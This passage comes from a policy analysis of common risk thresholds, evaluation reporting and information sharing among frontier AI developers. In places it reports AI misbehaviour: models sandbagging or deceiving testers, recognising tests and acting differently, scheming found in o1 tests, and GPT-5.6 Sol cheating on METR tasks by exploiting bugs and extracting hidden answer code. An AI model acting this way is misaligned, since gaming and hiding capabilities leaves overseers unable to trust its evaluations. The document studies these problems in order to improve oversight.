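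Pistillo would begin with the Forum and hand the work over to standards bodies later. As a precedent, he cites an industry consortium's method for rating the energy efficiency of servers, which later became part of an ISO/IEC standard. Starting with the Forum would save time, since ISO would have finished in about 2028 if it had begun work when Pistillo made his proposal in January 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum based *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) on discussions with outside biosafety experts as well as its members, and it seeks out researchers and policymakers in its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. But consulting outsiders does not let them decide what goes into the taxonomy. A new entry could require the Forum's members to run expensive tests or delay a release, so they would have an obvious reason to put off adding it. The Forum itself accepts that developers should not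 decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

A sensible compromise would be for the Forum to write the first version and for government AI institutes to approve it and any later changes. Pistillo and Stix regard the institutes as neutral and technically expert, though they propose that the institutes receive companies' information, not that they maintain a list. CAISI could approve the list for American companies, but other countries might not accept an American list. A dedicated body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, might eventually take over.

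### Objections to a detailed list

Pistillo considers the objection that researchers do not understand capabilities well enough to break them into parts, and that models improve too quickly for a list to keep up. It might be easier to define a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" more precisely. He replies that experts can start with the parts they agree on. That seems right, but it doesn't account for alternative routes to the same danger, which exist even in the short cyber chain. Automated tools can find flaws by feeding random input into a program, so a model that can run such a tool might manage step 2 without step 1. Testers who stopped after it failed step 1 would wrongly conclude that it was safe. A taxonomy has to record the known routes to a danger, and where there are too many to list, a well-worded broad level may be better.

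Companies could also train their models to do badly on the published entries. This would make a model safer if it removed the dangerous skill, but the score could fall while the skill remains, either because the company has trained the model on similar questions or because the model deliberately underperforms. The maintainer can publish the entries but keep the test questions secret. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. These measures help less when a company runs its own tests, because it then knows the questions.

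An early standard could make mistakes hard to correct. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 did not cover scheming, which later showed up in tests of its model o1. A standard based on that framework would have left scheming out, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. For a capability list, even two years may be too long. But if the list changed often, companies would have to keep redoing their matches and could no longer compare some new results with old ones. The maintainer would need to number each version and explain what had changed, as the Code already requires of companies when they update their frameworks.

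Detailed entries might also help attackers. The phrase "turns a flaw into a working attack" reveals nothing useful, but a list of the exact steps at which amateurs fail to make a pathogen would show attackers what to work on. Pistillo and Stix propose tighter protection for information as it gets closer to a red line, including classifying it if necessary. The maintainer could publish the general entries and keep the sensitive details in a restricted annex for companies and government AI institutes. The public could then check companies' matches for the early steps, but would have to trust the institutes to check the most dangerous ones.

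## Converting different thresholds into one minimum

A common list of capabilities shows which companies' thresholds are close together, but not where to set a shared minimum. Anterola and colleagues propose a way to derive one. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm, meaning the average damage a model would add per year. For automated AI research, they use the speed of AI progress instead. They give a dollar estimate for cyberattacks and a simple rule for automated research, but no number for biological weapons.

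### The harm formula

The method divides a risk into pathways, each of which is one kind of attack by one kind of attacker. The expected harm from a pathway in a year is

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm done by a success. A thousand attempts a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 million of damage, give an expected harm of $100 million.

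AI can raise any of the three. The harm it adds is the difference between each pathway with AI and without it, summed over all the pathways:

added harm = sum of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Here 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the baseline without it. The result also depends on who can use the model, so Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a factor, s, for how the model is released. They set s at 1 for a public interface, higher for open weights, which anyone can copy and strip of safeguards, and lower if only vetted users have access.

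P is usually the product of the chances of completing each stage, because an attacker has to get through one stage before starting the next. Suppose 100 attackers begin, 60 per cent of them complete the first stage, 50 per cent of those complete the second and 80 per cent of those complete the third. That leaves 60 attackers, then 30, then 24, so P is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. The stages do not have to be independent, because each percentage is a share of only the attackers who reached that stage.

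A model that doubles attackers' chance of completing any one stage doubles P. But if attackers already complete a stage 80 per cent of the time, their success rate there can rise by at most a quarter, so help with the hard stages can raise P the most. If attackers can complete a stage by either of two independent routes, they fail only when both routes fail. Two routes with a 50 per cent chance each therefore give a 75 per cent chance of completing the stage.

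Most of this structure comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Murray and colleagues choose attack scenarios, break them into parts, estimate the harm without AI, pick tests that indicate a model's ability, ask experts how the test results would change each part, and combine the answers. Their experts give ranges, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible harm. Anterola and colleagues use single values and leave ranges for later work.

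### The cyber calculation

The baseline is the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes about $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. The paper scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because these are harder to measure.

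Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals to states. They chose the values to add up to the total, so the split is an assumption. In one pathway, criminals in the middle tier attack large companies 50,000 times a year, succeed half the time and do $4 million of damage per success, which comes to $100 billion.

They then estimate how much harm a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would add. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. For the pathway above, the authors assume that the model leads to 10 per cent more attacks, or 5,000, and that 60 per cent of these succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The ten pathways together come to $67.9 billion a year if the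 model is publicly available, about 14 per cent more than the baseline.

This sum counts only the extra attacks and leaves the success rate of the original 50,000 unchanged, although many of those attackers could use the same model. If the original attacks also succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the pathway would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Making the same change across the three lower tiers would raise the total to about $164 billion. The general formula allows for this higher success rate, but the worked figures do not include it.

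The pathways also overlap, since criminals can use login details stolen in one attack to carry out another. Anterola and colleagues add the pathways together as if they were separate, but say that a mature version should model the links between them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which can represent how one event changes the chance of the next.

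### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption differs from the central case.

| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central case: Mythos Preview, public interface, $500 billion baseline | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| Model completes 2 of 10 simulated attacks, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did | $55.9 billion |
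| Model completes none | $49.9 billion |
| AI defences cancel half the added harm in the two lowest tiers | $43.1 billion |
| AI defences cancel all of it in those tiers | $18.25 billion |
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with strong safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, which they take from Californian law. The estimate for public access exceeds that amount in every row. Even if the true baseline were only the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, the estimate would still be about $2.3 billion. The paper's only strong claim is that public access exceeds $1 billion.

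They are right to be more careful about vetted access. The estimate of $0.32 billion assumes that vetting cuts exposure to a thousandth of the public level for the lowest tier of attackers, and to 9 per cent for states. These are guesses, and if the true figures were a little more than three times as high, vetted access would also exceed $1 billion. The calculation is more useful for setting a target. To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level. Auditors could test a company's safeguards against that target, although nobody has shown that any existing safeguards meet it.

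The row for a model that completes no simulated attacks is more troubling, because such a model would still add $49.9 billion. The two lowest tiers account for 73 per cent of the central estimate, and their crimes do not require the ability that the simulation measures. This row assumes that the weaker model would help low-skilled criminals as much as Mythos Preview does, which is probably too pessimistic, but the paper offers no way to work out how much less it would help. The formula therefore distinguishes between release conditions far better than between models, which is awkward for a method meant to help set capability thresholds.

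The paper also gives two estimates of the chance that a middle-tier attack succeeds. The simulation gives 60 per cent, but multiplying the chances of success at each stage, taken from a study of ransomware, gives 8.4 per cent. The paper does not resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, again because most of the harm comes from the lower tiers.

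### What to compare the harm with

The $1 billion comparison is weaker than the calculation. California's law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The estimate adds up a year of crime, most of it in small thefts and frauds that fall far short of the legal definition. Its baseline also includes spending on defence, which the law does not count. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these differences and use the figure only for its order of magnitude.

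Even so, $1 billion is a very low threshold for an annual total. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a rise in cybercrime of only 0.2 per cent would reach it. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the baseline were over $1 trillion, a 1 per cent gain in criminals' productivity would exceed even a $10 billion limit, and that many ordinary software improvements might produce such a gain. Limits this low cannot help a company decide which models to restrict.

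The central estimate of expected harm from public access to Mythos Preview reaches the Frontier Model Forum's limit of tens of billions of dollars but not OpenAI's limit of hundreds of billions, so using the higher limit would give a different answer. Before companies could use expected harm to set a common minimum, they would have to agree on the limit and on whether many small crimes count in the same way as one disaster.

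It would probably be better to keep the two separate. The cyber model attributes only $0.25 billion of the added harm to the two most sophisticated tiers of attacker, so it is of little use for assessing rare, very large attacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, studies one such danger, malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It estimates that such worms would plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year if AI gave a quarter of moderately skilled attackers the most important ability they lack. That condition is demanding, but a destructive worm attack is the kind of event that company frameworks and the Californian law were written to prevent.

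### From an estimate to a trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that does not depend on the dollar figures. For cyber, they propose a series of levels, and a model would reach the lowest if it could complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time with a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, whereas nothing in Anthropic's policy required a response. The proposed minimum would have required both companies to act.

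This is a real common minimum, and it is easier to defend than an estimate of worldwide damage. But its statistical rule needs repair. The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the matter. With the type of interval the paper uses, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent, so one lucky attempt is still enough. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 per cent would solve this, since two successes in ten would pass and one would not. However, this would mean defending a particular percentage, which the paper tries to avoid.

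The leading models had passed the lowest level by the time the paper appeared, so the higher levels matter more now. These cover finding unknown software flaws without help and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish, but the paper specifies them in much less detail.

Under the proposal, crossing the minimum should also lead to stronger safeguards and closer scrutiny, but should not by itself decide whether a company may release a model. The proposal follows *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which recommends that companies decide how much harm is acceptable, use this to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Setting limits on expected harm puts different dangers on one scale, so that a company doesn't unknowingly accept far more risk in one area than in another. It also makes the company choose a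 limit before it knows how its next model will score.

A company that can't move the limit can still lower the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that none of them controls the final number. This would help with P, but less with N, the number of attempts. The cyber total also depends heavily on N, and experts disagree most about it.

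Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found this when they applied the full method to nine kinds of attack. For one kind, nine security experts made estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. Their estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. Language models standing in for experts often predicted less added harm than the humans did. The results indicated that the best AI systems of the time increased the risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack, but the team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

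Such estimates would be hard to improve by waiting for crime figures. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. The central case's 14 per cent rise would be too small to detect against a baseline whose upper estimate is ten times its lower one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores, since one danger may involve a family of interacting scenarios. For now, a company would tell others more by reporting the range and its main assumptions than by reporting only $67.9 billion.

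### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but they do not put numbers into it. For cyberattacks, researchers can check their guesses against reports of real break-ins and against simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attack would succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

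The available tests also cover the wrong parts of the problem. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning, and the best model scores about 52 per cent on a practical virology test where experts average 22 per cent. The other stages depend more on materials, equipment and laboratory skills, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much a model helps with these. A model could become much better at planning without greatly changing the chance that an attack succeeds.

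That is only limited reassurance, because better design tools and automated laboratories are lowering some of the practical barriers. Some stages can also be completed by more than one route, so a calculation that includes only one route understates the danger.

Trials with people come closer to measuring the whole process, but their results are hard to interpret. The research organisation RAND found in 2024 that access to the language models of the time did not significantly change how workable people's attack plans were. In Anthropic's later trials, participants helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no reported margins of error, so the differences may be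 due to chance. A model might also do worse on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested.

According to the paper, researchers still lack a test that covers the whole process, that models have not already mastered and that outsiders can repeat. They also lack expert estimates, with ranges, of how much a model helps at each practical stage. A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on this for the EU.

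The paper does suggest a possible biological minimum. It would apply if, at the 90th percentile of simulations based on the experts' ranges, the overall chance of success rose by more than a set amount, such as a doubling, and the increase came mainly from the practical stages. Taken literally, this rule would need only one simulation in ten to show a doubling, so it would apply sooner when experts were less certain. That is cautious, and probably reasonable for a danger on this scale, but companies would have a strong reason to dispute the width of the ranges. The minimum would also concern attacks causing far more than the 50 deaths specified in California's law.

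*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how Luca Righetti combined historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to turn test results into estimates of how likely bioterrorism is and how much damage it would cause. Such estimates can help a government compare dangers or decide what to study next. But they are a poor basis for a minimum that all competitors must meet, because a company that disliked the result could replace the experts' guesses with its own, and nobody could show that the company was wrong.

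### A rule based on the speed of AI progress

Automated research has no single pathway to harm, so Anterola and colleagues look for something the companies' thresholds already share. Anthropic's April 2026 policy refers to AI progressing at twice the normal rate, measured over a year. OpenAI's Critical level refers to AI progressing at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several months" means three, and both companies start from the same normal rate, both thresholds amount to one extra year of progress. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, and three months at five times the normal speed produce fifteen months of progress.

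The five-fold version is the proposed common minimum because a model must be more capable to reach it, so a company that accepts either threshold should be able to accept this one. Google DeepMind's threshold gives no figure, so it is also compatible with this minimum.

To measure progress they propose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They take a company's new model and an earlier leading model that it released at least three months before, and divide the rise in the score by the time between them:

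rate = (new score − old score) ÷ (new date − old date)

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the normal one. The normal rate has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If it were updated to reflect recent rates, AI progress could accelerate steadily for years without crossing the threshold.

Mythos Preview, for example, scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by about 16.4 points a year, so progress had become 2.7 times as fast, well below the threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

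This rule is much easier to check than the cyber estimate, but it can miss important accelerations. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the threshold. Infrequent releases can also hide a shorter acceleration. Suppose a company progressed at five times the normal rate for three months and at the normal rate for the next nine, but released only one model, at the end of the year. Its average would be twice the normal rate, which is below the threshold, even though it had met the condition on which the rule is based. Adding a limit on total extra progress, such as one year's worth within any twelve months, would catch both cases if auditors could also see the scores of unreleased models.

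The rule also cannot show what caused the acceleration. A company might just have bought many more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether its spending on computing also jumped, but they argue that very fast progress could justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because defences against every other danger would have less time to catch up. Like the companies' own measures of speed, the rule reacts only after an acceleration has begun.

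## Making test results comparable

A common minimum requires a shared test, but companies can run the same test differently. Suppose two companies agree to strengthen their safeguards once a model completes a simulated network attack in a fifth of its attempts. Company A gives its model a debugging tool and lets it work all night. Company B supplies no tools and stops each attempt after an hour. B's model could be more capable than A's and still score lower, so A would pay for new safeguards while B, perhaps without intending to, avoided them.

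### What changes a result

Testers run a model through a harness, software that gives it the task, carries out its commands, and controls how much of its earlier work it can still access and which tools it can use. A model that can run code may solve a problem it could not solve by reasoning alone.

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. The number of attempts can affect results even more. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task each time, its average score is 20 per cent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant when a criminal can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one when the target would react to the first failed attack.

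Testers also rewrite their instructions until the model does well. They need to do this on separate practice questions, or they will fit the instructions to the questions whose results they report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keeping most of the rest for the final score.

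A model that refuses to help with an attack scores low on a capability test even if it could have helped. The Frontier Model Forum therefore separates tests of a model's maximum capability, which testers run before the company adds safeguards, from tests of how well the safeguards work. Companies need the first kind to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In those tests, testers may train the model further if the attacker they have in mind could do so.

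The version matters because a company may keep training a model after testers have examined it. Even an unchanged model can perform worse if the firm that runs it compresses its weights to save money or limits how much text it can read at once.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or exploit a flaw in the test to get a high score. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that both have become more common. Testers then have to decide how to treat a score gained by cheating.

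### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. But Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

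METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, and this method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, which is too low if Sol could have finished some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it avoided. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The choice also changes how Sol ranks. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours it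 would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Agreeing on one rule for handling cheating would help, but METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats. Two testers with the same rule could still get different results if one stated more clearly what was forbidden.

METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be correct, but it is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, so another evaluator could not reproduce it from the time horizon alone.

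### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules. It does not test a dangerous capability, but it shows how much the harness can affect a score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

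The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. With both harnesses set to "high", Astra scored 54.8 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the other, so the harness had a larger effect than the headline gap suggests. Across reasoning settings, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent in the other. An evaluator therefore could not use the effect of reasoning effort measured in one harness to correct a score from the other.

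Some journalists compared the results anyway. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

ARC Prize considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies, while OpenAI prefers the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

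OpenAI benefits from high scores on tests of general ability, so its argument calls for some caution. The argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities, where a company would usually prefer a low score. Criminals who use a product get the product's settings, so a test without those settings underestimates the danger. NAAIMES takes a similar position. It calls for testers to grade every model's answers in the same way, but accepts that a test of a model's best performance may need different prompts and settings for different models.

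A workable rule for thresholds would fix the grading and the computing budget but let testers choose the best harness and prompts for each model. However, the score would then partly reflect the testers' skill. Publishing a second score from a standard harness, as ARC Prize does, would show roughly how large that effect is.

### What the institutes learned by testing together

The government institutes have run three joint exercises since November 2024 to improve their methods. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. One half covered cyberattacks and the other fraud and leaks of private information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

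For the cyber half, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two open-weight models on two sets of hacking exercises, one with 40 professional-level tasks and the other with 79 easier ones. The teams first agreed on starting conditions, with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then changed different settings, such as the prompt, the tools or the token limit.

The choice of test had the largest effect on the success rate. Adding instructions to reason or removing a single tool did not change it significantly, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One model ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder set of tasks, but it had mostly been wasting them. On the easier set, each model solved about half the tasks in some attempts but not in others, so a single attempt per task would have given unreliable results.

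Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, clearly affected only one of the models. The researchers think this was because the models differed in two related settings that limit unlikely word choices. A test report that gave only the temperature would have omitted this probable explanation. The full report calls the sensitive model E, while the summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, calls it F.

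These results are compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 case. The teams made small changes, whereas ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in what a model can remember. The institutes' models were also much weaker than Astra, and UK AISI warns that a low token limit could hide the abilities of a more capable model.

The institutes recommend trying settings on a few tasks for each model before the full test, and making the token limit high enough that more tokens would not help. They also advise checking that every task can be solved. Faults in the test software occurred on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the two models failed, which may have lowered their scores.

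In the other half of the exercise, Singapore's institute ran about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human reviewers checked their judgements. The two models disagreed with the reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. A company that relied on such a model would tend to report its own system as safer than a company that used human reviewers would.

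### What a test report should contain

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the institutes agree that report templates make tests easier to repeat, but they have not agreed on how flexible a template should be. The signatories of the November 2026 Paris Call promised to publish non-sensitive results in standardised formats (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026).

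The table sets out a possible minimum, based mostly on what NAAIMES advises testers to record. The model, Heron, and all its results are invented. The test concerns the fourth step of the cyber chain described earlier, spreading through a network undetected.

| Field | Invented entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether Heron reaches the agreed threshold, an average success rate of 20 per cent |
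| Test | 40 tasks on simulated networks, version 2.1, unpublished |
| Model version | The version intended for release, with uncompressed weights, on the developer's servers |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Harness and tools | The developer's harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between steps; command line and Python; no internet |
| Limits | 5 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts per task, highest reasoning effort |
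| Prompting | Six prompts tried on 15 separate practice tasks; the best one used |
| Scoring | A program checks whether Heron reached the target undetected; people reviewed 60 attempts |
| Outcomes | 88 successes, 18 attempts with cheating, 294 other failures |
| Result | Average success rate of 22 per cent, counting cheating as failure (95 per cent interval: 14 to 30); at least one success on 22 of the 40 tasks |
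| Known problems | A software fault in two tasks; in nine attempts Heron wrote that it might be in a test |
| Testers | The developer; a government institute repeated ten tasks |

Heron has reached the threshold, although the interval leaves some doubt. If the threshold were 25 per cent, whether Heron had reached it would depend on how cheating was counted. Heron scores 22 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 23 per cent if those attempts are discarded and 26.5 per cent if cheating counts as success. Readers can calculate these scores because the report gives the number of attempts of each kind.

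The details also prevent false comparisons. Suppose a rival announces that its model "solved 40 per cent" of the same tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Heron's score on that measure is 55 per cent, but a reader who didn't know how the tasks were counted might think the rival's model was almost twice as capable as Heron.

Testers should also keep full records of what the model did, as NAAIMES recommends, so that others can rescore its attempts under a different rule. Who may see those records is a separate decision.

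A template for dangerous capabilities would have to cover more than NAAIMES's current guidance, which excludes agents, safeguards and uplift trials, though it refers testers of agents to a NIST draft. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Common tests or common reports

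Companies could run the same tests on their models, or keep their own tests and describe them in the same format. Common tests make comparison much easier, but they become less useful over time. Once the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and their models will then score higher than they would on unfamiliar questions.

A common test can also become too easy, and one that separates the leading models now may be of little use within months. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, and OpenAI released all three within about five months.

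Common reporting is quicker to introduce, because companies do not have to agree on the questions. It also suits uplift trials, which are hard to repeat. But even perfect descriptions of two tests do not show how to convert a score on one into a score on the other. Companies could get a rough conversion by running the same few older models on both. If one of these models scored 10 per cent on company A's test and 35 per cent on company B's, B's test would probably be easier. The conversion would be less reliable if the tests measured different skills.

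A government institute could avoid much of the leakage by writing its own questions and keeping them secret, so that no company could train on them in advance. It would test every company's model on the same questions and grade the answers the same way. Canada's institute supports part of this case, arguing that evaluators should publish their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive biological or cyber questions, to prevent both misuse and leakage into training data.

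A secret test may not stay secret if the institute reaches the model through the company's servers, because the company then receives the questions. The institute would need a binding promise that the company will not keep them, a copy of the model on its own computers, or a steady supply of new questions. Companies also cannot find faults in a test they cannot see, and the joint exercise suggests that such faults are common. A second institute could check the questions, and the first could publish them after it stops using them.

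The institute would still need the developer's help to bring out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its harness and a version of Sol without its usual safeguards. Without such help, the institute might underestimate every model it tested, some more than others.

The best arrangement is probably secret common tests for the few levels that oblige companies to act, and standard reports for everything else. Companies would also keep running their own tests for those levels. If a company's result differed sharply from the institute's, the two could compare their reports field by field to find the cause.

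## Deciding what is shared, with whom and when

A test report that is detailed enough for others to check can also help people who want to misuse AI models. The report on Heron would show a rival company how to test its own model properly, but the same tools and prompts could help a criminal get more out of a similar model. Companies therefore need rules on who receives each piece of information, and when.

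### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. In information sharing, developers, researchers and governments continually exchange safety knowledge, usually before anything has gone wrong. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because it has to. In incident response, the company contains the event and recovers from it. Its engineers and lawyers lead this work as the event unfolds, with help from outside specialists or government agencies in serious cases.

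The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how incident response, reporting and sharing differ. OpenAI's efforts to contain its model were incident response. A formal notice to a regulator would be reporting. Explaining to Google how the model had got out, so that Google could check its own test systems, would be sharing.

A model that reaches a capability threshold during training has not caused an incident, so its developer would tell others only voluntarily unless a law or agreement required developers to report reaching the threshold.

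The Forum warns against letting participation in a sharing scheme trigger legal duties to report, because companies would then share less. The concern is reasonable, but a company could exploit the separation between sharing and reporting by telling its peers about a serious event and never telling the authorities. A duty to report should depend on what happened, whether or not the company has discussed it elsewhere.

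### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main information-sharing scheme among developers is described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the Forum's members signed the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum and the companies' lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections, and had also tried out some briefings. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on malicious uses of its models.

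The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might share a hacking group's methods or the traces it leaves behind.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act without human control.

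Sharing is voluntary and began among the members only. Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as designing tests, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. They may not use it to build a better product. That rule is presumably hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns which tool brought out a rival model's hacking ability will still know it when working on a coding assistant.

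After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the scheme to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum says this work has made members' models safer.

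Outsiders can't check that claim. The Forum's three public updates on the scheme do not give the number of findings each company has shared, how quickly it shared them or what the others changed as a result. None includes a case in which one company warned the others that a new model had reached a dangerous level. The Forum says members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but its specific examples concern flaws and defences. Harmonising thresholds depends mainly on the third category, capabilities of concern, about which there is the least public evidence.

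The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What companies could tell governments

Governments could start receiving information before a model exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests eight things a company could disclose before a large training run:

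- when training will start and end
- how much computing power it will use
- what kinds of data it will use
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it may approach a threshold
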